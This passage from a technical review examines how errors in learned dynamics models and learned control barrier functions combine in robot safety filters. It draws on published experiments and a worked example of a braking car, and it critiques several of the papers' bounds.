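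The table combines their main comparison with an appendix test, in which they stopped training the filter's model early to make it less accurate:

| Barrier trained with | Model in the filter | Mean prediction error | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded transitions | True dynamics | 0 | 99.52% | 55.91 |
| Recorded transitions | Learned | 0.0148 | 98.28% | 54.93 |
| Recorded transitions | Learned, half the training | 0.0293 | 97.03% | 52.44 |
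| Recorded transitions | Learned, a quarter of the training | 0.0446 | 96.32% | 51.91 |
| Learned model | Learned | not given | 94.64% | 46.40 |

Replacing the true dynamics with learned ones in the filter raised the failure rate from 0.48% to 1.72%. Also training the barrier through the learned model raised it to 5.36%. Using the least accurate model in the filter, with three times the usual prediction error, still kept the failure rate below 5.36%.

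These results support keeping the model out of training, but they do not isolate the effect of model error. Tayal and colleagues barely describe how they trained the last barrier, so its loss or choice of actions may also differ. They do not report a barrier trained by the same procedure with the true dynamics in place of the learned model, which would have separated these effects.

Their explanation for the drop, that the model generated actions outside the recorded data, is also doubtful. The recorded turn rates were spread evenly across the permitted range, so few of the generated actions should have fallen outside the data. The drop more likely came from errors that accumulate from one predicted state to the next.

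The vehicle is also an easy case, with three state variables and one action that always affects the heading in the same way. Tayal and colleagues also tested their method on five simulated robots with many more state variables. It had the fewest violations of a speed limit there, but they did not repeat the comparison between the two ways of training. On the vehicle, the barrier trained through the model still did better than three earlier methods (including that of Robey and colleagues), which were safe in 92.5% to 93.6% of episodes.

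It is also unclear which τ produced the 98.28%. Tayal and colleagues write that they used τ = 0.9 in the main experiments, but 98.28% matches their result for τ = 0.99, while τ = 0.9 gave 97.72%. Either value leaves the barrier somewhat cautious. With turn rates spread evenly between −1 and 1, a perfectly fitted barrier is based on a maximum turn rate of roughly 0.5 radians per second for τ = 0.9 and 0.82 for τ = 0.99, although the vehicle can reach 1.

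Another appendix test is weak evidence that the filter tolerates errors in the learned dynamics. To imitate such errors, Tayal and colleagues added random noise to the filter's commands, up to 20% of the possible action. The share of safe episodes stayed between 97.8% and 98.3%, and the three earlier methods were just as insensitive to the noise. This noise averages zero and changes at every step, so most of it cancels out, whereas errors in a learned model are usually of the constant kind. A random error of 0.2 radians per second changes the vehicle's heading by about 0.02 radians over a second, while a constant error of the same size changes it by 0.2.

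### Training the model and the barrier together

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the learned model at both points. In their method, PECTS, the robot's dynamics and the regions where it is safe are initially unknown, but a sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. As the robot moves, PECTS records its transitions and these labels, and periodically retrains the dynamics model and the barrier.

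The dynamics model is an ensemble of neural networks. Network e predicts a mean μ_e(x, u) and a covariance matrix Σ_e(x, u) for the next state. Because the next state is random, the barrier condition applies to the expected value of h:

E[h(x⁺)] ≥ κh(x)

In the experiments, κ is 0.95 and each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so while h is positive, its expected value may fall by at most 5% per step.

Computing this expectation for a neural network takes many samples. Kaypak and colleagues avoid the work with a Lipschitz constant L_h of the barrier. The average of h over the possible next states can then be only so far below its value at their mean. This gives a surrogate condition that is stricter but quick to compute:

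Γ_e(x, u) = h(μ_e(x, u)) − κh(x) − L_h √tr(Σ_e(x, u)) ≥ 0

The trace tr(Σ_e) is the sum of the variances of the state variables. The barrier network's structure keeps its Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit throughout training.

The training loss is a weighted sum of three averages:

- On safe states, max(0, ε₊ − h(x)) penalises values of h below ε₊.
- On unsafe states, max(0, h(x) + ε₋) penalises values above −ε₋.
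- On the recorded states and actions, max(0, ε_fea − Γ_e(x, u)) penalises a surrogate condition that holds by less than ε_fea, averaged over the ensemble.

The learned model appears only in the last term, which evaluates it only at actions the robot has already taken, so the objection that training queries unseen actions does not apply. A wrong model can still distort the barrier's shape, but not the safe and unsafe labels, which come from the sensor.

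The controller does evaluate new actions. It generates many action sequences for the next 25 or 40 steps and simulates each one with randomly chosen members of the ensemble. When a sequence breaks the surrogate condition, the controller replaces its opening with one that passes. If it finds no acceptable sequence after five attempts, it ignores the task and looks for actions that maximize Γ_e.

### How much the model error can cost

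Kaypak and colleagues prove how far an error in the model can lower the true barrier condition. Let ε_μ be a bound on the distance between the true and predicted means of the next state. Let ε_q be a bound on how much the model underestimates the spread, measured by the square root of the trace. If the chosen action satisfies the surrogate condition with slack ν, then:

E[h(x⁺)] ≥ κh(x) + ν − L_h(ε_μ + ε_q)

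Model error therefore lowers the value of the condition by at most L_h(ε_μ + ε_q), so the true condition holds whenever the slack is at least this large. The proof applies the Lipschitz constant once to the error in the mean and once to the error in the spread.

For the car with h = d − v²/10, L_h is 2.24 at speeds up to 10 m/s. Suppose the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² when d = 15 metres and v = 10 m/s. The model predicts that h will fall from 5 to 4.90 in one step, and the minimum allowed is 4.75. If the predicted spread is 0.05, the surrogate condition subtracts 0.11, which leaves a slack of about 0.04. If the brakes deliver only 80% of the command, the predicted speed is off by 0.01 m/s, which reduces the slack by at most 0.02. The condition therefore still holds in this step, although d − v²/10 remains the wrong barrier for these brakes.

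The result also requires values for ε_μ and ε_q that hold at every step, which Kaypak and colleagues do not estimate for their trained models. Their controller requires only that Γ_e is zero or positive, so it leaves no slack for model error. The third term of the loss encourages such slack, but only on the training data. When the condition holds at every step, they combine it with bounds on the exit probability.

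### PECTS in simulation

The experiments used three simulated robots: a unicycle, a car-like robot, and a double integrator, whose actions set its acceleration. Each robot had to follow a circle between two rows of obstacles in one task and drive to a goal in another. Kaypak and colleagues compared PECTS with a method that uses the same type of dynamics ensemble but has a classifier instead of a barrier and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every predicted unsafe state. The other baselines, PPO-Lag, CPO and Constrained Update Projection (CUP), learn without a dynamics model.

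They trained five policies per method and task and tested each in 200 episodes:

| Method | Training episodes | Safe episodes in the worst of six tasks | Goal reached: unicycle | Goal reached: car | Goal reached: double integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECTS | 500 | 100% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Ensemble with classifier | 500 | 89.5% | 90.8% | 77.4% | 99.5% |
| PPO-Lag | 5,000 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 3.4% | 99.3% |
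| CPO | 5,000 | 94.7% | 44.2% | 0.3% | 100% |
| CUP | 5,000 | 76.6% | 84.1% | 4.5% | 98% |

PECTS was the only method with no unsafe episodes. The ensemble with a classifier is the most useful comparison because it also plans with a learned model. It was unsafe only when the car-like robot followed the circle, and it earned more reward than PECTS in all three circle tasks. The barrier was therefore safer than the classifier in only one task, although PECTS also reached more goals.

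Two of the robots can stop instantly because their actions set the speed directly. The double integrator cannot, but its sensor enlarges each obstacle in proportion to the square of the robot's approach speed, as v²/10 does for the car. The designer therefore builds a stopping distance into the labels before learning starts. Kaypak and colleagues acknowledge that needing such a sensor is a limitation. They also did not train a barrier without the model-based term, so the experiments do not show whether using the model in training helped or hurt.

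### Barriers on the latent states of world models

A robot that works from camera images has no ready-made state variables. A world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. Several recent methods train a safety function on these latent states, often using only transitions that the world model has predicted.

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound much like the one for PECTS. If the model's prediction of how fast the latent state changes is off by at most ε, and h has Lipschitz constant L on the latent states, then the true system falls short of the barrier condition by at most Lε. With α(h) = a·h, the system stays in the set where h ≥ −Lε/a, just as it would with an ordinary barrier that has the same shortfall.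 The guarantee requires that the encoder map no unsafe physical state into this larger set.

The error ε can be large because the latent state lacks information. If it contained the car's distance to the wall but not its speed, no amount of training would let the model predict how fast the distance falls. For speeds between 0 and 20 m/s, the best fixed prediction is 10 m/s, which can be off by up to 10 m/s. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of missing information. In an estimation gap, the observations do not reveal a critical quantity, such as the temperature in a cooking task. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it happens, but the model cannot reliably predict it from earlier observations.

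World models can also predict safe outcomes for unsafe actions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a vehicle that never entered a forbidden area. When the model had to predict what would happen if the vehicle drove in, it predicted a jump to a safe position. A safety function trained on such predictions will classify the approach to this area as safe.

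UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats any transition on which they disagree too much as a failure. In a test with 1,000 starting positions, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack without toppling the top one. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, in 30% with a filter trained on the world model alone, and in 20% with UNISafe. The share of runs that ended without success or failure rose from 1% to 8%.

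One of their baselines, conservative Q-learning, trained the safety function without imagined transitions, and the arm failed in 33% of runs. Avoiding the model in training did not improve safety in this task, contrary to what Tayal and colleagues found on their vehicle. The training methods also differ in other ways, so neither result settles whether avoiding the model improves safety.

Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a vehicle entering a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed, and the vehicle hit an obstacle. Another filter, which compared its safety function with the value expected from the next step, also failed to react because the safety function was trained on the same wrong model and was consistent with it.

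Cao and Bansal instead measure the model's error directly by comparing the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new image at each step. Adaptive conformal inference converts recent errors into a radius, which tends to grow after an error exceeds it and shrink otherwise. The filter then uses the lowest safety value within this radius of the next predicted state. In the slippery zone, the radius grew quickly and the vehicle turned away in time.

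Cao and Bansal also tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Across 480 runs, they replayed recorded throws with four filters. When the images reached the world model ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the others. It takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others. It also reacts only after an error has appeared, and they claim no formal safety guarantee.

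Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, reverse the design of Tayal and colleagues. They train on the learned model's imagined transitions but do not use its predictions in the filter. Their network Q(z, u) takes a latent state z and an action u, and directly returns the safety value that will follow. The filter checks thousands of actions and picks the one closest to the proposed action among those whose value is high enough. Q has to be accurate for the actions the filter checks, so half of the training runs follow the robot's ordinary controller and half follow a cautious one.

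The filter leaves out the world model for speed. Checking 30 actions with the model took 115 milliseconds, and checking 50 exceeded the computer's memory, while Q checked 7,600 in about 10 milliseconds. In 60 trials, a real robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. It succeeded in 38% of trials without a filter and 80% with this one, which prevented every spill. A filter that switched fully to the cautious controller also prevented every spill, but the arm lifted the bag in only 38% of trials.

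The world model's errors still affect a filter that leaves the model out, because Q has already learned from them. Cao and Bansal compare the predicted next state with the next image, but this filter computes no separate prediction to compare. To detect these errors, the designer would have to keep the world model running alongside the filter, though this takes only one prediction per step instead of thousands.

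## How errors in the dynamics and in the barrier combine

Most of the bounds so far cover one error at a time. A controller that learns both the dynamics and the barrier, such as Kaypak and colleagues' controller, uses them in the same inequality, where their errors can add, multiply or cancel. A margin that ignores how the errors are related can be too small, or so large that no action satisfies the inequality.

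### Expanding the barrier condition

Let h be a barrier that is valid for the true system and ĥ the learned one. Three errors separate the condition the filter checks from the true one:

- The gradient error e is ∇h − ∇ĥ.
- The value error Δh is h − ĥ.
- The model error r is the difference between the true rate of change of the state and the model's prediction F̂ = f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u.

Substituting these into the true barrier condition gives:

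h' + α(h) = ∇ĥ·F̂ + e·F̂ + ∇ĥ·r + e·r + α(ĥ + Δh)

The filter can compute only ∇ĥ·F̂ and α(ĥ). The gradient term e·F̂ is present even when the model is perfect, and it tends to grow with the machine's speed. The dynamics term ∇ĥ·r is the part of the projected residual that learning has not removed. The product term e·r appears only when both the gradient and the model are wrong. The error in the value of ĥ changes how fast h can fall under the condition.

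The product of the two errors is usually the smallest term. If the gradient is off by 25% and the model by 20%, their product is 5%. Halving both errors cuts the product to a quarter, so this term matters mainly early in learning and in states far from the data.

A learned function can have a small error in its values but a large error in its gradient. Suppose a learned distance function has ripples 1 centimetre high that repeat every 10 centimetres. Its values are accurate to a centimetre, but its slope, which should be 1, can be off by 0.63.

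A system has many valid barriers, and the errors depend on which one the designer chooses as h. A large gap between ĥ and h is harmless if ĥ is also a valid barrier.

### A car with the same mistake in both places

Suppose the car's brakes deliver 80% of the command, but the designer assumes full strength both in the filter's model and when deriving the barrier. The learned barrier is then d − v²/10, while d − v²/8 is valid. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, the valid barrier requires a braking command of 3.75 m/s². At that command, the terms are:

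| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change the filter computes | −10 + 2 × 3.75 | −2.5 |
| Gradient term | −0.5 × −3.75 | +1.875 |
| Dynamics term | −2 × 0.75 | −1.5 |
| Product term | −0.5 × 0.75 | −0.375 |
| True rate of change | sum of the above | −2.5 |

The three error terms cancel exactly at every speed and every braking command. The valid barrier falls 1.25 times as steeply with speed as the learned one, and the real brakes are 0.8 times as strong as the model's, so the product of slope and braking strength is the same in both cases.

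The harm comes from the error in the barrier's value. The filter computes ĥ = 5, but the valid barrier is only 2.5. It therefore lets the barrier fall at 5 metres per second instead of 2.5, and commands braking of 2.5 m/s² instead of 3.75. If the driver keeps coasting, after about 0.8 seconds the car can no longer stop in time.

Correcting only one of the two mistakes has uneven effects. The table shows what happens from 15 metres and 10 m/s if the driver coasts and the filter does all the braking, with α(h) = h:

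| Barrier | Brake strength in the filter's model | First braking command (m/s²) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| d − v²/8 | 80% (correct) | 3.75 | No collision |
| d − v²/10 | 80% (correct) | 3.125 | No collision |
| d − v²/8 | 100% | 3.0 | Hits the wall at 2.4 m/s |
| d − v²/10 | 100% | 2.5 | Hits the wall at 2.1 m/s |

Correcting the barrier alone makes the crash slightly worse. The car brakes harder at first, but the filter then treats 4 m/s² of commanded braking as enough at the boundary and commands more only after the car has crossed it. Correcting the model alone prevents this crash, but a car that approaches from far away at 30 m/s still hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

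The errors can also add. Suppose the designer makes the barrier more cautious by using d − v²/6 but keeps full brake strength in the filter's model. This barrier is steeper in speed than the valid one, so the gradient term and the dynamics term both lower the true rate of change below the filter's estimate. At 3.75 m/s² of braking, the gradient term is −3.125, the dynamics term is −2.5 and the product term is +0.625, so the filter overestimates the rate of change by 5. It requires only 3.5 m/s² of braking, while the valid barrier d − v²/8 requires 3.75 m/s², even though the more cautious barrier has a much lower value, −1.7.

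### The worst-case form

Long, Dhiman and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints*, turn the expansion into a filter. In the worst-case version, the designer supplies a bound E_g on the length of the gradient error, a bound E_h on the value error, and a bound E_F on the error in the matrix that contains f and g. The filter requires:

∇ĥ·F̂ + α(ĥ − E_h) ≥ E_g‖F̂‖ + (‖∇ĥ‖ + E_g) E_F √(1 + ‖u‖²)

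The right-hand side contains the worst-case effect of each of the three error terms, including the product. The filter again solves a second-order cone program, which becomes the ordinary quadratic program if all the bounds are zero.

Long and colleagues point out that the bound is not tight, because they minimise each term independently. The car shows how much this can cost. Suppose the designer knows that the speed part of the gradient is off by at most 0.5, the deceleration by at most 20% of the command, and the value by at most 2.5. If the car brakes at b, the gradient term can cost 0.5b, the dynamics term 0.4b and the product term 0.1b. The condition becomes:

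−10 + 2b − b + 2.5 ≥ 0

This requires braking at 7.5 m/s², above the limit of 5 m/s², although 3.75 m/s² is enough. No permitted action passes unless the car is at least 17.5 metres from the wall, even though it can stop in 12.5 metres.

The published inequality is even stricter. It uses only the lengths of the error vectors, so it allows for an error in how the barrier depends on distance, even though the designer knows that dependence exactly. Multiplying this possible error by the speed of 10 m/s raises the required braking to about 10.1 m/s².

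If the designer instead treats the brake strength as one unknown number k between 0.8 and 1, the barrier for each k is d − v²/(10k). The brakes slow the car by k times the command, so k cancels out of h' and affects only the value of the barrier. The worst case is k = 0.8, which requires exactly 3.75 m/s². The range of possible brake strengths has not changed, so the filter is less cautious only because it no longer allows for combinations of errors that cannot occur together.

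### The probabilistic form and a missing term

In the probabilistic version, Long and colleagues describe the barrier and the dynamics by two independent Gaussian processes. They take α(h) = a·h and require the mean slack to be at least its standard deviation s times the Cantelli multiplier. Their variance is:

s² = ∇ĥᵀ Σ_F ∇ĥ + F̂ᵀ Σ_g F̂ + a²σ_h² + 2a c·F̂

Σ_F is the covariance of the predicted motion under the chosen action, σ_h² is the variance of the barrier's value, and Σ_g is the covariance of the barrier's gradient. The vector c contains the covariances between the value and the gradient.

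This probabilistic formula omits the term tr(Σ_g Σ_F), the variance of e·r, which is part of the variance of the product of two independent Gaussian vectors. The worst-case version includes the corresponding term.

The omission comes from a lemma by Dhiman and colleagues, which Long and colleagues cite for this step. The proof squares the trace of a matrix where it should take the trace of the squared matrix. For example, the product of two independent random variables, each with mean zero and variance 1, has a variance of 1, but the lemma gives zero. For correlated vectors, the lemma can also overestimate the variance. The squared length of a vector of n independent standard normal variables has a variance of 2n, but the lemma gives 2n². Dhiman and colleagues use the lemma for barriers of relative degree two, so the margins for those barriers may be too small or too large.

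The missing term is negligible when both estimates are good. For the car, suppose the standard deviations are half the actual errors: 0.25 for the gradient, 10% of the command for the deceleration and 1.25 for the value. At p = 95%, including the term raises the required braking by only 0.02 m/s².

The variance the formula misses matters more when both the gradient and the predicted motion are poorly estimated. If we ignore the value error and treat these two quantities as single numbers with standard deviations as large as their means, the formula misses a third of the variance. A condition meant to hold with 80% probability is then guaranteed to hold with only 73% probability, and one meant to hold with 99% is guaranteed 98.5%. If both means are zero, as they can be far from any data, the formula gives no margin for these errors.

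The repair is to add the trace term. This term is quadratic in the action and never negative, so the filter's problem remains a second-order cone program.

The different treatments give very different commands for the car at 15 metres and 10 m/s. The probabilistic rows use the standard deviations above, with the value and gradient errors perfectly correlated because both come from the same wrong stopping distance:

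| Treatment of the errors | Braking required (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 2.5 |
| Probabilistic, p = 80% | 3.3 |
| One unknown brake strength, at least 80% | 3.75 |
| Probabilistic, p = 95% | 4.5 |
| Separate limits on each part of the gradient and motion | 7.5 |
| Limits on the lengths of the error vectors | 10.1 |

The 80% filter brakes too little here because the actual errors are two standard deviations from the estimates.

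### Errors that come from the same data

Long and colleagues assume that the barrier and the dynamics are independent. This is reasonable for their robot, which learned its dynamics from recorded motion and its barrier from laser scans, but not when both are learned from the same log of human interventions.

Treating dependent errors as independent can make the calculation too cautious. If both of the car's errors come from the unknown brake strength, they cancel in h' whatever that strength is, but a calculation that assumes independence still gives h' a standard deviation of 1.2 m/s at a braking command of 3.75 m/s².

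Assuming that the errors are independent can also make the calculation too optimistic. If the barrier tends to be too steep in speed in the same states where the model overestimates the brakes' strength, the gradient and dynamics terms both lower the true rate of change, so the slack varies more than it would if the errors were independent. The product term also raises the average slack, but when the errors are small this increase does not offset the wider spread. The lemma of Dhiman and colleagues has terms for both effects, but they disappear once the designer assumes independence.

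When the dynamics and the barrier are learned from the same data, their largest errors also tend to occur in the same situations. Ordinary driving produces few records of hard braking near a wall. Suppose the estimated gradient of h and the estimated effect of the brakes are both accurate to 10% in ordinary driving, but only to 50% in hard braking. The true effect of hard braking on h then lies between 0.25 and 2.25 times the estimate. If only one estimate were that poor, the range would be 0.45 to 1.65. The average test error doesn't show this problem, because most test records come from ordinary driving. The designer therefore needs error bounds for the states and actions that occur in an emergency.

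An error in the barrier can also go undetected if the model used to check it has a matching error. If the designer checks d − v²/10 against the model that assumes full brake strength, the barrier passes, because full braking gives exactly h' = 0 on the boundary. Passing this check doesn't show that the barrier is safe for the real car. Cao and Bansal's test in a slippery zone showed the same problem with a safety function trained on a wrong world model.

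When both errors have the same cause, a single measurement can reveal both. If the engineer brakes fully on an empty road and measures 4 m/s² instead of 5, they can correct the model and recalculate the barrier. But if a neural network learned the barrier from demonstrations, there is no braking constant to change, so the engineer has to retrain the network.

### Long and colleagues' tests

Long and colleagues simulated a small wheeled robot (a TurtleBot) that had to follow a path among unknown obstacles. They first trained a neural network on 40,000 short recordings of the robot's motion under random commands. During each run, a second network learned the distance to each obstacle from noisy laser scans. They used this distance minus the robot's radius as the barrier.

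Both networks used dropout, which switches off random neurons at each evaluation. The spread of repeated predictions served as the estimate of uncertainty. The table gives the share of successful runs, with 10 runs in each of 10 environments:

| Sensor noise (standard deviation, m) | No margin | p = 20% | p = 40% | p = 80% | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
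| 0.02 | 65% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 37% | 72% | 89% | 96% | 100% |

The margins clearly helped, and larger margins helped more. The three probabilistic filters used multipliers of 0.5, 0.8 and 2 standard deviations. The worst-case filter used 3.89 standard deviations for each error and added the resulting terms, so its bounds are also statistical estimates, and the actual worst case could exceed them.

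Larger margins made the robot follow its path less closely. In one environment, at the middle noise level, the average deviation from the path was 0.67 with p = 80% and 0.81 with the worst-case filter. In another example, the worst-case filter allowed no path to the left of an obstacle, so the robot went around the right side. Computation time rose only a little, from 9 to about 11 or 12 milliseconds per step.

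The dropout estimates of the barrier error were too low, and they became worse as the noise increased:

| Sensor noise (cm) | Dropout estimate (cm) | Measured barrier error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 2.42 | 4.63 |

At the highest noise level, the estimate was about half the measured error. The margins still worked, partly because Cantelli's inequality is conservative and the worst-case filter used a large multiplier. The worst-case filter also derived its bound on the gradient error from the standard deviation of the barrier's value, even though a function can have accurate values and the wrong slope.

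These tests give little evidence about how the two errors combine, because only the sensor noise varied. The dynamics model was accurate throughout, with an average test loss of 0.0037. The commands also set the robot's speed directly, so it had no stopping distance, and a wrong model could not invalidate the barrier as it does for the car.

### Separate probability budgets

A designer can avoid the gradient and product terms by giving the filter a cautious barrier whose formula is known exactly, as Leung and Paré (2025) do in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*. A port-Hamiltonian model describes a machine by its stored energy and by the rules for how energy flows between its parts. Leung and Paré assume that these rules and the effect of the action are known, and they learn the energy function with a Gaussian process.

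The learned energy determines both the barrier and the drift. The car's barrier, d − v²/10, is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Energy is useful here because the stopping distance is the car's kinetic energy divided by its maximum braking force, so uncertainty in the energy makes the stopping distance uncertain too.

Leung and Paré handle the two uncertainties in separate steps:

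1. They replace the uncertain barrier with a lower bound h_B, which uses the most harmful energy within a credible band. The true energy lies in this band everywhere with probability at least 1 − η_B.
2. They enclose the drift at each state in an ellipsoid that contains the true drift everywhere with probability at least 1 − η_D.
3. The filter enforces the barrier condition for h_B against the worst drift in the ellipsoid.

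If the drift is in its ellipsoid, the machine stays where h_B ≥ 0, and if the energy is also in its band, this region lies inside the true safe set. Both conditions hold with probability at least 1 − (η_B + η_D), so if η_B and η_D are each 5%, the machine stays in the true safe set with probability at least 90%.

The sum is valid however the two errors depend on each other, which matters because both come from the same Gaussian process. It may be pessimistic, since the actual probability of failure would be 5% if the two failures always occurred together.

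The same idea works well for the car. If the brakes deliver between 80% and 100% of the command, d − v²/8 is a lower bound on every possible barrier, and its gradient is known, so the only remaining uncertainty is in the dynamics. With the weakest brakes, the condition requires 3.75 m/s², half of what the separate error limits required.

But the lower bound must itself be a valid barrier. Suppose the designer subtracts the value error of 2.5 from the learned barrier and uses d − v²/10 − 2.5. At 10 m/s, this has the same boundary as d − v²/8, but the wrong slope. On the boundary, the weakest brakes would need a command of 6.25 m/s² to keep the barrier's value from falling. Leung and Paré assume that the filter always has a solution rather than deriving this from the credible band.

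The suggested radius for the ellipsoid at a single state is √(2 ln(1/η_D)) standard deviations, which is 2.45 for a budget of 5%. This is correct for a drift with two uncertain components, but with four, the true drift would fall outside the ellipsoid 20% of the time. Making the bound hold at every state requires a larger radius still.

The filter was tested on a simulated mass on a spring, with limits on its position and energy. Each trial used a model trained on 20 noisy measurements. Violations became more frequent as the two budgets increased, and the energy budget had a greater effect than the drift budget. More training data reduced the violations. The trials varied the two margins separately but not the two errors, because both errors came from the same learned energy function.

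### How much the filter's action can change

How much the combined errors change the filter's command depends on how strongly the action affects the barrier. For the car with full-strength brakes, a braking command of 1 m/s² raises h' by v/5, which is 2 at 10 m/s but only 0.4 at 2 m/s. If the correct command is 2.5 m/s² at both speeds and the filter underestimates each of these increases by 0.1, its command is too high by 0.13 m/s² at 10 m/s and by 0.83 m/s² at 2 m/s.

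*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* gives a general bound of this kind. Its filter chooses a correction w to the rate at which the action changes, subject to p·w ≥ q. The vector p describes how w affects the barrier condition, and q is the effect that condition requires. The smallest w that satisfies the inequality is qp/‖p‖² when q is positive, and zero otherwise.

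Let ε_p and ε_q be bounds on the errors in p and q, σ and p̄ the smallest and largest possible lengths of p, and q̄ the largest possible q. The paper proves that learning errors change the correction by at most:

(p̄/σ²)ε_q + (q̄/σ² + 2p̄²q̄/σ⁴)ε_p

The change in the action is at most this quantity times the length of a control step, plus similar terms for the learned nominal controller. The errors in p come from errors in the barrier's gradient and in the predicted effect of the action, as in the expansion above.

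The term with σ⁴ suggests extreme sensitivity when the action has little effect, but it is a product of the proof. The vectors p/‖p‖² for the true and learned p differ by exactly the distance between the two p's divided by the product of their lengths. Using this identity gives a smaller bound:

ε_q/σ + q̄ε_p/σ²

If the effect of the action varies by a factor of five, the coefficient of ε_p in the original bound is 51 times as large as in this one. Small values of σ are still dangerous, but less so than the original bound suggests.

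The bound compares two actions after one step and does not establish safety. In the braking example, the first command is wrong by only 1.25 m/s², but the car crashes. The theorem also covers only a single barrier condition without actuator limits. The researchers do not claim that its constants hold for the filter they deploy, which has several conditions, limits on the action and slack variables.

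### Racing with wrong friction

The main test in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* used a simulated small racing car on a cluttered track. A neural network learned the car's dynamics, and emergency manoeuvres simulated with this network provided the labels for the barrier. An error in the learned dynamics therefore affects both the filter and the barrier.

The researchers checked the dynamics network and the barrier separately. After one second, the network's predicted position was typically off by 8.5 centimetres. The obstacle barrier had the correct sign for 99.7% of test states. They subtracted a margin of 0.2 from the barrier, the smallest tested value at which it classified no unsafe test state as safe. But the labels for this check came from the same learned dynamics, so the margin covers only errors in fitting the barrier, not manoeuvres that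 work in the model and fail on the real track.

The table gives results for 200 track layouts. The planner alone chose actions by simulating many possible sequences, and the two filters then corrected its choices:

| Filter | Unsafe runs at 3.5 m/s | Unsafe runs at 4.0 m/s | Successful runs at 4.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 | 168 |
| Hand-derived, for a simplified vehicle | 58 | 70 | 55 |
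| Learned dynamics and barrier | 0 | 0 | 169 |

The hand-derived filter made driving much more dangerous than no filter. Its barrier and dynamics both came from a vehicle model that leaves out tyre slip and actuator delays. The test does not separate the effects of the two errors or rule out other differences between the filters, but it shows how badly a filter can perform when both parts come from the same wrong model.

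The learned filter failed at 6 m/s. At this speed the front tyres reached the limit of their grip, and the estimated effect of steering on the wall barrier shrank and changed sign. The filter then steered the vehicle into the wall.

Another test lowered the road's friction without retraining anything. This makes the dynamics model wrong, and also the barrier, because some of the emergency manoeuvres behind its labels may no longer work. The researchers used 16 layouts at 4.0 m/s:

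| Friction (training value 1.0) | Unsafe runs, planner alone | Unsafe runs, with filter | Successful runs, planner alone | Successful runs, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The filter still helped, although with 16 layouts the difference in safety at the lowest friction could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The barrier condition was harder to satisfy on the slippery track, so the filter relaxed it, and lost its formal protection, in 1.4% and 1.0% of the steps, compared with 0.16% at the original friction.

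### Testing both errors separately

A brief search found no published experiment that varies the error in the dynamics and the error in the barrier separately. The friction test changes both together. Tayal and colleagues compared barriers trained with and without the learned dynamics, but the training method may have differed as well.

A suitable experiment would start with a simulated machine whose dynamics are known and a barrier computed by reachability. The researcher could then change the model and the barrier separately, as in the four-row table for the car, and should vary the direction of each error as well as its size. In the braking example, a barrier that is too shallow in speed partly offsets the error from the weak brakes, while one that is too steep adds to it. Zero-mean random errors would mix these cases and could make a dangerous combination look harmless.

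## From a condition at each step to safety over a whole run

Most of the probabilities so far apply to one state at one moment, but a machine has to stay safe for a whole run. A filter that checks the barrier condition 100 times a second makes 500 checks in five seconds. If the condition holds with probability 99% at each check and the failures are independent, it holds at all 500 with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

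If the failures share a cause, such as a wrong estimate of the brakes' strength, they tend to occur together. In the extreme case, the condition fails at every check or at none, and the probability that it always holds is 99%. The designer can therefore infer little about a whole run from the probability for a single step without knowing how the failures depend on each other.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, warn that risk can accumulate over a run even when every step is safe with high probability. For barriers of higher relative degree, Dhiman and colleagues state that the whole trajectory stays in the safe set with the probability chosen for each update. This does not follow for a run with many updates, because their constraint limits the chance of failure at each update separately.

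With some kinds of noise, no controller can keep a system safe indefinitely. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives the example of a point that has to stay within 1 of zero on a line. At each step, the controller can place the point anywhere, and then Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves it. Even if the controller places the point at zero every time, the point leaves the safe range with probability 32% at each step and has only a 2% chance of staying in it for ten steps. This is why guarantees for noisy systems usually cover a fixed number of steps.

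### Why one failed check need not end in a crash

When a barrier condition fails, h is falling faster than the filter allows, but the machine may still have plenty of room. If the car's h is 5 metres and falls at 7 metres per second instead of the permitted 5, then by the next check, a hundredth of a second later, the car has lost only 2 centimetres more than permitted. The filter then starts from the lower value of h and requires slightly harder braking.

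The 0.7% is therefore the probability that the condition never fails. The probability of staying safe can be much higher, depending on how close the machine is to the boundary and whether the failures keep pushing it in the same direction.

### Covering every state or every step

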